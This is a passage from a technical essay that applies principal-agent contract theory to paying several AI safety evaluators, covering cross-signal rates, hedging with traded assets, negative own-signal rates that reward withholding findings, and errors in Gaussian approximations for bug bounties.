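where a_j is its effort and ε_j is normal noise with standard deviation ν_j. Its effort costs c_j a_j²/2 and its risk aversion is γ_j, so evaluators can differ in all three respects. The developer measures each signal by its value in money. If one evaluator's findings are worth twice as much as another's, the conversion doubles ν and divides c by four. The product cν² stays the same, and so does the best rate per dollar of value.

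Let z_ij be the amount by which evaluator i's pay rises for each unit of signal j. Then z_ii is the own-signal rate (b in the single-evaluator formula), and the others are cross-signal rates. With a fixed sum f_i, evaluator i receives

pay_i = f_i + Σ_j z_ij x_j,

where Σ_j means the sum over all n signals. For a contract that lasts one period, its certainty equivalent after the cost of effort is

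f_i + Σ_j z_ij a_j − c_i a_i²/2 − (γ_i/2) Σ_j ν_j² z_ij².

Evaluator i can change only its own effort, so the condition is the same as for a single evaluator:

a_i = z_ii/c_i.

The cross-signal rates have dropped out. They make A's pay vary with B's luck, which A can't influence, so they give A no reason to work more or less. A also doesn't need to guess how hard B is working, because A's best effort is the same either way. This assumes that no evaluator can influence another's results.

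It also assumes that evaluators respond to pay, which is less obvious when the evaluator is an AI system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal AI agents, treats this as something to measure, because a contract is "only an incentive if the agent's policy can act on it". An AI evaluator that works equally hard at every rate behaves like one with an infinite c, so paying it by results produces no extra effort.

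### Reducing the problem to one quadratic

In the paper's model, the developer has CARA preferences, with coefficient γ_P, over the average of signal minus pay across all evaluators. As before, it sets each fixed sum just high enough for the evaluator to sign, so it bears all the evaluators' effort costs and risk premiums.

Some of the luck in each signal also stays with the developer. If signal j comes out one unit higher by chance, the developer gains one unit and pays out the sum of all the rates on that signal. It keeps

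u_j = 1 − Σ_i z_ij.

Before subtracting what the evaluators could earn elsewhere, the developer's certainty equivalent per evaluator is

(1/n) Σ_i [z_ii/c_i − z_ii²/(2c_i) − (γ_i/2) Σ_j ν_j² z_ij²] − (γ_P/2) Σ_j ν_j² (u_j/n)².

The terms in the square brackets are the value of evaluator i's effort, the cost of that effort and the evaluator's risk premium. The last term is the developer's risk premium. In the rest of this section, "the developer's net value" means the whole expression.

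Ben Tahar and colleagues let the developer's contract depend on the entire history of every signal, so pay need not be linear. To handle so many possible contracts, they use a general result from Hernández Santibáñez's *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure* (2022). The contract's value to each evaluator changes as results come in, and choosing a contract amounts to choosing how strongly that value responds to each signal at each moment. The best response strengths are constant over time, for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave in the one-agent case, so the resulting pay is linear in the final signals.

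What remains is to maximise the expression for net value. Its squared terms all carry minus signs, so it is concave and has a single peak, where every slope is zero. For the cross-signal rates this gives

z_ij = γ_P u_j/(nγ_i),

and for the own-signal rates

(γ_jν_j² + 1/c_j) z_jj = γ_Pν_j²u_j/n + 1/c_j.

Multiplying the first equation by γ_i gives γ_i z_ij = γ_P u_j/n. The left side is proportional to the cost to evaluator i of bearing slightly more of signal j's luck, and the right side is proportional to the cost to the developer. These costs are equal at the best rates, so nobody could gain by passing on a little more of the risk. Insurers that pool their losses follow much the same rule. According to *Optimal risk exchanges*, an actuarial paper, exponential utilities lead to linear shares of the losses. Here, each evaluator's share of another's luck is inversely proportional to its own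 risk aversion.

The equation for the own-signal rate contains the same trade in risk, plus the rate's effect on effort, which introduces 1/c_j.

Both equations contain u_j, which itself depends on the rates. Substituting them into its definition gives

u_j = γ_jc_jν_j² / [(1 + γ_jc_jν_j²)(1 + γ_PS_j/n) + γ_Pc_jν_j²/n],

where S_j is the sum of 1/γ_i over all evaluators except j. A designer computes u_j for each signal and then reads off the rates. Because each signal has its own set of equations, replacing evaluator B with a noisier one that has the same γ changes only the rates on B's signal. Adding a fourth evaluator changes all of them.

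The result matches known formulas in two special cases. If γ_P is zero, the cross-signal rates vanish and each own-signal rate is 1/(1 + γcν²), the formula for a single evaluator. If n is 1, the own-signal rate is the rate Abi Jaber and Villeneuve found for a risk-averse payer.

The fixed sum follows from the evaluator's willingness to sign:

f_i = r_i − z_ii²/(2c_i) − Σ_{j≠i} z_ij z_jj/c_j + (γ_i/2) Σ_j ν_j² z_ij²,

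where r_i is what the evaluator could earn elsewhere. The third term takes back what evaluator i can expect to receive from the others' results. Anyone who copies the contract from the paper should be careful at this point. The last line of the paper's theorem shows only the payment on the agent's own signal, while the explanation below it includes the payments on all the signals. The fixed sum is right only if the contract contains them all.

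### Three identical evaluators

Suppose a developer hires three evaluators for one period, with γ, c and ν all equal to 1. The table shows the best contract for a developer that is indifferent to risk, for one with γ_P = 3, and in the limit of extreme risk aversion.

| γ_P | Own-signal rate (= effort) | Cross-signal rate | Luck left with developer, u | Evaluator's risk premium | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
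| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | r |
| 3 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.184 | r − 1/7 |
| Extreme | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.220 | r − 0.20 |

In the middle row, γ_P/n = 1, so the formula gives u = 1/(2 × 3 + 1) = 1/7. Each cross-signal rate is therefore 1/7, and the own-signal rate is (1/7 + 1)/2 = 4/7. The three rates on any signal add up to 6/7, which leaves 1/7 with the developer. For the fixed sum, the second and third terms of the formula are 8/49 each and the risk premium is 9/49, so the developer subtracts 7/49, or 1/7, from r.

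Suppose one unit is $100,000, each evaluator's outside option is r = 1, and the signals are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Separate contracts at a rate of 0.5 would pay them $175,000, $125,000 and $100,000. The contract for γ_P = 3 would pay about $178,600, $135,700 and $114,300. C gets $14,300 more, even though its own result was zero, because A and B together did better than expected. If they had together done worse than expected, C would have received less than $100,000 for the same result.

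A cautious developer would want cross-signal rates because they let it shed luck with a smaller increase in risk premiums than raising own-signal rates would. With own-signal rates of 0.5 and no cross-signal rates, the developer keeps half the luck in each of the three signals. Each evaluator already carries a lot of its own luck, and its risk premium grows with the square of its exposure. Raising an own-signal rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.055 to that evaluator's risk premium, while the extra effort is worth 0.045 after its cost, for a net loss of 0.010. Giving the same 0.1 of the luck to an evaluator that has none of it yet adds 0.005 to that evaluator's premium. Splitting it equally between two such evaluators adds 0.0025 to their combined premiums.

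For γ_P = 3, the developer's net value per evaluator is 0.125 if it keeps the rates of 0.5 and zero. It rises to 0.167 if the developer rules out cross-signal rates but chooses the best own-signal rate, two thirds, and to 0.214 under the full contract.

The ability to spread risk lowers the own-signal rate from 0.67 to 0.57, which also reduces effort. The cross-signal rates don't affect effort directly, but they give the developer a cheaper way to shed risk, so it needs to place less risk on the evaluator that produced the signal. Koo and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with quadratic costs, where team contracts sometimes gave weaker incentives than separate ones.

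A much simpler contract, which gives each evaluator a third of the sum of the three results, also frees the developer of all risk. But each evaluator then receives only a third of what its effort produces, so effort falls to 0.33. Holmstrom analysed this free-rider problem in the same 1982 article. The developer's net value is 0.11 per evaluator, compared with 0.20 under rates of 0.6 for an evaluator's own result and 0.2 for each colleague's, which also leave the developer without risk. A bonus pool should therefore pay more for an evaluator's own results than for its colleagues'.

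### When luck is worth nothing to the developer

With a single evaluator, the best rate for a risk-averse developer depended on whether a lucky result makes the developer better off. The calculations so far assume that it does. This assumption suits a bounty, because a flaw found by luck is as useful as one found by hard work. When payment depends on accuracy scores from planted flaws, a lucky guess raises the payment without benefiting the developer.

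Ben Tahar and colleagues don't treat this second case, but the derivation is easy to repeat. The developer's payoff now depends on the average of effort minus pay, so the luck it bears in signal j is −Σ_i z_ij. Substituting this for u_j in the two equations for the rates gives the new contract. For the three identical evaluators and γ_P = 3, the own-signal rate is 3/7, or 0.43, and the cross-signal rates are −1/7. The cross-signal rates have changed sign, so A now loses money when B does well.

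The negative cross-signal rates are meant to steady the developer's bill, although they resemble competition between the evaluators. When B has a lucky month, the developer owes B more and recovers part of that by paying A and C less. In the limit of extreme risk aversion, the own-signal rate is 0.4 and the cross-signal rates are −0.2. The rates on each signal then add up to zero, so the evaluators divide a fixed total bill among themselves. Each evaluator still has a reason to work because its own-signal rate is positive.

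| | Luck is worth its face value | Luck is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical signal | Real flaws found | Accuracy on planted flaws |
| Rates for γ_P = 3 (own, cross) | 0.57, 0.14 | 0.43, −0.14 |
| Rates in the extreme limit (own, cross) | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40, −0.20 |
| What the developer gets rid of | Uncertainty about results minus pay | Uncertainty about the total bill |

For many signals, only part of the luck will be worth something to the developer. If exactly half of it is, the best contract for these three evaluators has own-signal rates of 0.5 and no cross-signal rates, however risk-averse the developer is. The ordinary single-evaluator contract already passes that half on to the evaluators. A designer who can't tell whether the share is more or less than half doesn't know whether the cross-signal rates should be positive or negative, and has a good reason to leave them out.

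### More evaluators

Adding evaluators spreads the risk over more people and averages out the luck. The next table keeps γ_P at 3 and returns to the case where luck is worth its face value. Its last two columns show the developer's best result if it bans cross-signal rates.

| n | Own-signal rate | Each cross-signal rate | Net value per evaluator | Own-signal rate, no cross-signal rates | Net value, no cross-signal rates |
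|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | none | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.039 | 0.240 | 0.57 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.249 | 0.51 | 0.246 |

At n = 100, the own-signal rate is almost exactly what a risk-neutral developer would choose, and net value is close to the 0.25 that developer would get. Ben Tahar and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of identical agents grows, each cross-signal rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the own-signal rate approaches 1/(1 + γcν²), which doesn't contain γ_P. With a hundred evaluators, the full contract would need 9,900 cross-signal rates to raise net value by about one percent, which is too small a gain to justify the effort.

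But this depends on modeling the developer as caring about the average. Wasa and colleagues subtract the sum of all salaries from the payer's reward, which seems closer to how a company would view its budget. As n grows, the average varies less and the total varies more. Multiplying a coefficient for the total by n gives the coefficient for the average, so a developer with a coefficient of 1 on the total has γ_P = 3 with three evaluators and γ_P = 100 with a hundred.

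Without cross-signal rates, this developer's best own-signal rate stays at two thirds and its net value at 0.167 per evaluator, however many it hires. With them, hiring a hundred evaluators raises net value to 0.249 per evaluator, because each one bears a tiny share of the risk from everyone else's luck. The developer's risk aversion therefore stops mattering in a large group only if the contract includes cross-signal rates. The advice to ignore those rates in a large group is safe for a developer that cares about the average, but it lowers net value for one that is just as cautious about the total.

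Large groups also make it more likely that one evaluator's work helps another, for example when a team shares an attack that others can build on. The model of Ben Tahar and colleagues leaves this out. *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren, 2026), which builds on *Contracting theory with competitive interacting agents* (Élie and Possamaï, 2016), includes it but assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk. In the 2026 model, cross-signal rates affect how risky pay is but not effort or average pay, so the payer can drop them without losing anything.

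To encourage helpful work, the payer instead raises the own-signal rates of agents who help others the most. It also deducts the part of each agent's result that came from other agents' help. If all agents help one another equally, with a strength of 0.5 over a contract of length 1, the rate starts at about 1.65 and falls to 1 by the end, because the effects of early work have longer to spread. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues show that a payer can compute the contract for infinitely many agents and apply it to N agents, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

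Another limitation is that effort in the LQG model raises the signal directly, whereas an evaluator that spends its first week building tools may produce no findings until the second. Wasa and colleagues designed their method to cover delays like this. They illustrate it with a weight on a spring, where a push changes the weight's speed at once and its position only afterwards. However, this more flexible method usually gives no formula for the rates, so the designer has to solve the equations numerically.

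### Unequal evaluators

Real evaluators differ a lot in how much risk they can bear. Suppose the developer hires a large testing firm with γ = 0.5, a small firm with γ = 1 and a single researcher with γ = 2. Their costs and noise are the same as before (c = ν = 1), γ_P is 3, and luck is again worth its face value to the developer.

| Pay of | Per unit of the large firm's signal | Per unit of the small firm's signal | Per unit of the researcher's signal | Fixed sum |
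|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm (γ = 0.5) | **0.74** | 0.25 | 0.31 | r − 0.36 |
| Small firm (γ = 1) | 0.11 | **0.56** | 0.15 | r − 0.12 |
| Researcher (γ = 2) | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.38** | r + 0.01 |
| Left with the developer | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | |

The bold figures are the own-signal rates, which also equal effort. The researcher has the weakest incentive and works about half as hard as the large firm, only because risk costs the researcher more. The large firm acts partly as an insurer, since its pay depends almost as much on the researcher's results (0.31) as the researcher's own pay does (0.38). It accepts the lowest fixed sum relative to its outside option because it can expect to earn from the others' good results.

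This arrangement is efficient in the model, but a testing firm would be hard to persuade to accept it. The firm would have to stake a large part of its income on the work of a researcher it doesn't supervise and may never have met. It would also want to know how good the researcher is. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs, noise and risk aversion, so the firm can work out what the researcher's results will be worth on average. If it overestimates them, it signs a contract worth less than its outside option.

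Differences in noise have a similar effect. If the noise in C's signal is doubled in the example with three identical evaluators, so that ν = 2, the single-evaluator formula would give C a rate of 0.2. In the team contract, C's own-signal rate is 0.37, and the other two each get a rate of 0.21 on C's signal. A noisier signal leaves a risk-averse developer with more risk to pass on, and every evaluator, including C, takes a larger share of it. The rates on the signals of A and B don't change.

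A mistake about the value of luck would also be most expensive here. If the luck in C's signal is worth nothing to the developer, the best rates on that signal are about 0.16 for C and −0.05 for each of the others. A designer who used the paper's formula for a noisy accuracy test would set C's rate at more than twice its best value.

### How cautious is a developer?

All the cross-signal rates depend on γ_P, which is probably very small for large companies. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, cites interviews in which the decision analyst Ronald Howard typically found that top executives had risk tolerances of about a sixth of the book value of their firm's equity. Risk tolerance is one divided by the CARA coefficient, so this rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of γ_P for any company with published accounts.

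In the three-evaluator example, γ_P = 3 on the average corresponds to a coefficient of 1 on the total. With money in units of $100,000, that is a risk tolerance of $100,000, which by Howard's rule implies a firm with $600,000 of equity. This might be a small nonprofit or a new startup. A developer with $6 billion of equity would have a risk tolerance of $1 billion and a coefficient of 0.0001 on the total. Its best cross-signal rate for the same three evaluators would be about 0.00005, so an evaluator would receive $5 for every $100,000 of a colleague's results. Such a developer can use the single-evaluator formula for each evaluator separately.

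However, the people who sign the contracts may be more cautious than the company. Howard's figure describes decisions that executives make for a whole firm, while a safety team with a fixed annual budget may be unable to overspend even slightly. If such a team pays for accuracy on planted flaws, it is close to the extreme case with rates of 0.4 and −0.2, where one evaluator's bonus comes out of the others' pay.

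## Hedging with a traded asset, and when the formula pays for less effort

The contracts so far base pay only on test results. Ben Tahar and colleagues add a third instrument by letting pay also vary with the price of a traded asset, such as a carbon credit, that is correlated with the signals. The price contains information about luck but not about effort. If an evaluator tends to be lucky when the price rises, a payment that falls as the price rises cancels part of that luck and makes the evaluator's income less risky.

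### One evaluator and one asset

Let R be the asset's return over the contract, minus its expected value and divided by its standard deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between R and the noise in the evaluator's signal. Pay becomes

pay = f + bx + hR,

where h is the traded-asset rate. The variance of pay is b²ν² + 2ρνbh + h². A developer that is indifferent to risk wants this to be as small as possible for any given b, because it has to compensate the evaluator for the risk. The best choice is

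h = −ρνb,

which leaves a variance of b²ν²(1 − ρ²). The own-signal rate is then

b = 1/[1 + γcν²(1 − ρ²)].

The hedge therefore has the same effect as a more precise signal. With γ, c and ν equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.6, it removes 36 percent of the variance. The best rate rises from 0.5 to 0.61, and the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.305. With a correlation of 0.2, the surplus rises only to 0.255, which probably wouldn't cover the legal cost of drafting the clause.

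An evaluator that can trade the asset could also buy this hedge in the market, without involving the developer. The model leaves out such trading.

### The two regimes

With several evaluators, each has a traded-asset rate, h_i, in addition to the own-signal and cross-signal rates. In the paper's notation, the correlation between signal i and the asset is ρ_i/√n. The signals are still independent of one another.

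If the developer is nearly indifferent to risk, it can work out each evaluator's contract separately. Every own-signal rate is positive, and every h_i has the opposite sign to ρ_i, as with one evaluator. But cross-signal rates now appear even though the developer isn't trying to shed risk. The asset's price reflects B's luck as well as A's, so hedging A with the asset exposes A to B's luck. A small rate on B's signal removes that exposure and makes the hedge more accurate.

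Someone has to take the other side of each hedge. If A's pay falls when the asset rises, the developer gains when it rises and loses when it falls. A risk-averse developer dislikes this, and in the limit of extreme risk aversion it accepts no exposure at all:

Σ_i h_i = 0, and Σ_i z_ij = 1 for every signal j.

The first condition makes the traded-asset rates cancel out across the team. The second passes all the luck in each signal on to the evaluators. For three identical evaluators with γ = c = ν = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the best contracts are:

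| γ_P | Own-signal rate | Cross-signal rate | Traded-asset rate | Net value per evaluator | Net value without the asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.218 | 0.214 |
| Extreme | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The asset is most valuable to the least risk-averse developer. In the last row, the contract no longer uses the asset, because three identical rates can sum to zero only if each is zero. When evaluators differ, some can have positive rates and others negative, so one evaluator takes the other side of another's hedge.

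### What would the asset be?

The traded asset could now be a developer's own shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Suppose an evaluator is paid for confirmed flaws, and flaws tend to come to light when the developer's shares are falling. Then ρ is negative and the best h is positive, so under the formula the evaluator gains when the shares rise and has a reason to keep a serious flaw quiet. If ρ were positive, the evaluator would gain when the shares fall and have a reason to exaggerate.

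The sums could be substantial. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) is an example of how far such a price can jump. A 34 percent rise would add about $25,000 to the pay of a single evaluator with γ = c = ν = 1 and ρ = −0.6, regardless of what the evaluator found. This assumes that money is in units of $100,000 and that the share's return has a standard deviation of 50 percent over the contract.

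Shares also break the model's assumption that effort doesn't move the asset's price, since a report of a dangerous flaw might well move it. Independence rules would be hard to satisfy too. The US audit rule that bars contingent fees also treats an accountant with a direct investment in a client as not independent. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, counts methodological independence among the things outside assessors can offer.

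The price of computing power is a better candidate. When it falls, an evaluator with a fixed budget can run more tests and will probably find more. So ρ is negative, and pay should rise when computing is expensive, which resembles an ordinary cost-adjustment clause. Evaluators can't change the price by working harder, and the clause gives them no reason to prefer one verdict over the other.

A market in this price is still forming. The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and B200, in early October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but missed that date because it lacked regulatory approval (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By 29 October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its request for input on such products, and exchanges were still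 preparing to launch them (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's chief, Terrence Duffy, had meanwhile complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). A developer and an evaluator don't have to wait for the futures, though, because their contract needs only a published price that both accept.

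A compute price has two other problems. If the price affects every evaluator's results, those results will move together, which violates the model's assumption of independent signals. And a developer that supplies the tokens removes most of the risk directly, so there is little left to hedge.

Credits for using the developer's models, which OpenAI already offers its assessors, seem to be the closest match to the paper's tokens. But they aren't traded on an open market, and the developer sets their price. If a contract promised a fixed number of credits, the developer could change an evaluator's pay by changing that price. The paper's contract avoids this problem by dividing the sum owed by the token's final price, so the token is only the means of payment unless h makes the pay depend on that price. Credits could be used in the same way.

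A traded asset is useful only if there is risk to hedge. If an evaluator accepts no pay contingent on its findings, then b = 0, and the best h for a risk-neutral developer is also zero. The asset could therefore matter only for bounties, or for accuracy pay if the rules allow it.

### A negative rate for one's own results

The paper finds that when the payer is risk-averse and the agents are unequal, an agent's own-signal rate can fall below zero, so the agent loses money when its own results improve. A contract with a negative rate would pay an AI evaluator to test less than it would for a flat fee, or to leave findings out of its report.

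Ben Tahar and colleagues demonstrate this with four agents. The first four columns of numbers below are their parameters, rounded. The other columns follow from their formulas for an extremely risk-averse payer, except the last, which follows from the same model without the asset.

| Agent | c | γ | ν | ρ | Traded-asset rate | Own-signal rate | Own-signal rate, no asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
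| 1 | 0.0017 | 2.33 | 1.40 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 1.94 | 1.95 | −0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.85 | −1.84 | **−0.82** | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 1.72 | 1.55 | −0.61 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

All four agents' signals tend to be high by luck when the asset falls. Agents 1, 2 and 4 have strong incentives, so luck affects their pay a lot, and the contract hedges this by making their pay rise with the asset. The traded-asset rates must add up to zero, so agent 3, which is the least risk-averse, takes the other side of all three hedges. Its pay therefore rises when the asset falls, which is also when its own signal tends to be high by luck. A negative rate on that signal reduces agent 3's risk, while a positive rate would add to it.

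Lost effort would normally make the developer hesitate to set a negative rate, but agent 3 has almost no effort to lose because its cost coefficient is about 15,000 times agent 1's. Even if everyone worked at the ideal level, agent 3 would contribute only about 0.005 percent of the team's surplus, so its role is to be a financial counterparty.

The paper attributes the reversal to an agent's large exposure to the asset relative to the group. That exposure comes from the contract as much as from the agent's work, since agent 2's signal is more closely correlated with the asset, yet agent 2's rate stays well above zero. Ben Tahar and colleagues prove that, in the limit of extreme risk aversion, an agent's own-signal rate can be negative only if its traded-asset rate doesn't have the usual sign, which is opposite to its ρ.

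Agent 3's rate can turn negative without extreme risk aversion on the payer's part. The rate starts at about 0.32 for a risk-neutral payer and crosses zero near γ_P = 0.629. If money is in units of $100,000, that threshold corresponds to a risk tolerance of about $640,000 for the total bill, which is typical of a company with about $3.8 million of equity by the rule of thumb linking risk tolerance to equity. A large developer's risk aversion would be far below the threshold, though a safety team with a fixed budget might be above it.

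The reversal can also occur at cost ratios well below 15,000. Suppose evaluators A and B have γ = c = ν = 1, while C has γ = 0.5, ν = 0.3 and c = 100, and ρ is 0.8 for all three. An extremely risk-averse developer would give C a rate of −0.05 on its own signal and give A and B a rate of 0.52 each on C's signal, so a better result from C would lower its own pay and raise its colleagues'. A cost ratio of 100 is still large, but an AI evaluator whose effort hardly responds to pay would look like C in the model. The problem seems to disappear when differences are modest. In the paper's six-agent example, where costs range from 1 to 2.5, every agent's rate on its own signal stays positive in the same limit of extreme risk aversion.

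### Can a constraint on effort fix it?

Ben Tahar and colleagues describe the negative rate as a "malus-type effect", a malus being the opposite of a bonus, and don't present it as advice to punish good work. They say it makes economic sense only because their model allows negative effort, which means lowering the quality of disclosure or disclosing too little. The model also has no limited liability or collateral requirement. They suggest that requiring effort to be at least zero could rule out such behaviour.

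The formula predicts an effort of only about −0.03 for agent 3, but the real response could be far larger. The prediction assumes that pushing a signal down is as hard as pushing it up, whereas an evaluator that has already found a flaw can suppress it without any work. At a rate of −0.82, withholding findings worth $100,000 would earn it $82,000.

Requiring non-negative effort doesn't remove the negative rate either. Under that constraint, an evaluator with a negative rate does no extra work instead of doing damage. This makes contracts with negative rates more attractive to the developer and leaves the value of all the others unchanged, so if the best rate was negative before, it still is. A designer has to constrain the rate itself and then compute the contract numerically. A contract also can't make it impossible for an evaluator to leave something out of a report.

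### Leaving the asset out

Dropping the asset solves the problem without a numerical search. The earlier formulas for the own-signal and cross-signal rates then apply, and every quantity in them is positive except γ_P, which may be zero. So no own-signal rate can be negative, however unequal the evaluators are. Every cross-signal rate is positive if the developer is risk-averse. If luck is worth nothing to the developer, the cross-signal rates are negative, but the own-signal rates are still positive.

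For agent 3, the rate without the asset now rises with the payer's risk aversion instead of falling. It is 0.24 when the payer is indifferent to risk, 0.36 at γ_P = 0.629 and 0.61 in the extreme limit.

Dropping the asset loses the hedge. In the extreme limit, this reduces the net value of the paper's four-agent team by only about 0.3 percent, because nearly all the value comes from agents whose noise is tiny compared with their output. In the example with A, B and C, the reduction is about 9 percent. A developer might accept a loss of that size to avoid a contract under which an evaluator earns more by finding less.

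## Checking whether the test results are close enough to Gaussian

The rates computed so far assume that luck follows a bell curve. That assumption lets a designer value uncertain pay as M − γV/2, from its mean and variance alone. When pay m has some other distribution, a CARA evaluator's certainty equivalent is

−(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γm)],

where E is the average over all possible outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. This expression depends on the whole shape of the distribution. A designer can compute both values for a proposed contract, and the gap between them is the error, in money, from assuming a bell curve.

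### Scores averaged over many test cases

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 test models, some with planted flaws, and earns $500 for each correct verdict. It gets 80 percent right on average, the cases are independent, and its risk-aversion coefficient is 1/20,000 per dollar. This pay is worth about $39,900 to the evaluator under both the exact calculation and the Gaussian approximation, which differ by less than a dollar. With 20 cases at $2,500 each, they differ by about $13. So even with a small test set, the approximation changes the risk premium only slightly.

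Non-Gaussian results can do more harm to the designer's estimate of the noise. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the true accuracy. They computed the usual 95 percent error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent items tend towards a bell curve. At 100 questions, the bars contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time.

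The usual method fails most obviously after a perfect score. It estimates the noise from the observed accuracy, so 20 correct verdicts out of 20 give an estimate of zero. A developer who put ν = 0 into the formula 1/(1 + γcν²) would get a rate of 1, however risk-averse the evaluator was. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would still allow for an error rate of up to 16 percent. They decline to name a test size above which the usual method is safe. They also note that the theorem doesn't directly cover scores that aren't simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms.

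Independence between cases can matter more than their number. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems that are variants of shared templates. When a small language model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, which makes the variance about 12 times as large. At $500 per correct answer, the risk premium would rise from about $45 to about $530. In the earlier example with γ = c = 1 and ν = 0.5, the same increase in variance would cut the best rate from 0.8 to 0.25.

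The effect is much smaller for some tests. In Qiu's analysis of coding tasks, 40 tasks from two software repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Neither result concerns people or systems looking for dangerous behaviour, but a developer that plants 100 flaws based on 10 ideas should expect a similar problem.

### One rare discovery

A bounty for a single serious flaw is a much harder case. Suppose an evaluator with the same risk aversion has a 2 percent chance of earning $50,000 and otherwise earns nothing. The mean is $1,000 and the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 50,000², or 49 million. The mean-variance formula gives

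1,000 − 49,000,000/40,000 = −$225,

while the exact calculation gives

−20,000 × ln(0.98 + 0.02e^(−2.5)) ≈ $371.

The value of −$225 can't be right, because this bounty never costs the evaluator anything. Variance counts an unusually large gain as just as bad as an unusually large loss. This is harmless for a Gaussian, which is symmetric, but a bounty has only the large gain. Correcting for skewness changes the value to $755, and also correcting for the thickness of the tails changes it to $192, so adding correction terms one at a time isn't much use either.

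| Prize, at a 2% chance | Average pay | Mean-variance value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40 | $38 | $38 |
| $10,000 | $200 | $151 | $158 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | −$225 | $371 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | −$2,900 | $401 |

The chance of winning is the same in every row, so rarity alone doesn't make the formula inaccurate. The size of a single payment relative to the evaluator's risk tolerance, 1/γ, which is $20,000 here, matters more. If flaws turn up independently at random, the formula undervalues the pay by about 5 percent when the payment per flaw is half the risk tolerance, and by 21 percent when it equals the risk tolerance. When the payment is twice the risk tolerance, the formula gives a value of zero.

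These percentages are the same whether the evaluator expects one finding or a thousand. With a thousand findings, the total looks like a bell curve, but so much money is at stake that the value of the payment to the evaluator depends on the far tail, where the curve fits badly.

The exact value this evaluator places on a 2 percent chance of a prize also never exceeds $404, however large the prize. A developer that wants more effort from such an evaluator would do better to pay for smaller, likelier successes than to double the top prize.

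Any payment based on a single yes-or-no signal is linear, because it has only two points: f if there is no flaw, and f + B if there is one. The problem is the rule for choosing B, not the linear pay. In the LQG model's effort formula, a = b/c, an extra percentage point of success is worth one percent of the prize, or $500, but to this evaluator it is worth only $187.

The derivation can be repeated with the exact certainty equivalent. Suppose flaws turn up at random at a pace proportional to effort, the cost of effort is quadratic, and the developer is indifferent to risk. If each flaw is worth D to the developer, the best prize B satisfies

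D = B + (e^(γB) + e^(−γB) − 2)/γ.

A $50,000 prize is therefore best when finding the flaw is worth about $255,000. If the designer used the variance implied by the LQG formula's own forecast of effort, the formula would set the prize at about $62,000. That mistake would lose the designer fairly little money, but the forecast is more than three times the evaluator's actual effort.

A developer can also deliberately turn a detailed score into a yes-or-no payment. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026) study a risk-averse agent who chooses between low and high effort, with Gaussian noise and only two possible payments. The best rule pays the higher amount when the results are sufficiently more likely under high effort than under low effort.

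For example, a developer could set a pass mark of 14 correct verdicts out of 20. An evaluator who guesses would pass about 6 percent of the time, and one with 80 percent accuracy would pass about 91 percent of the time. If careful work costs the equivalent of $10,000, the payment formulas of Jeong and colleagues give about $16,000 for a pass and a charge of about $660 for a fail. If the evaluator can't be charged, the payment for a pass has to rise to about $17,600, which adds about $1,500 to the developer's average bill.

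### How unevenly money and success are spread

Most bounty programmes pay by severity, so an evaluator's earnings depend on how bad a flaw is as well as on whether they find one. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's new security bounty had paid an average reward of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300. The table adds figures from Quinn for OpenAI's programmes in early 2026, from Google (2025) for Chrome, and from SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* for all of Google's programmes.

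| Programme | Average | Largest reward | Largest divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, April 2023 | $1,288 | $6,500 (paid) | 5 |
| OpenAI security, early 2026 | $591 | $100,000 (on offer) | 169 |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | $500 | $7,500 (on offer) | 15 |
| Google Chrome, 2024 | about $10,100 per valid report | $100,115 (paid) | 10 |
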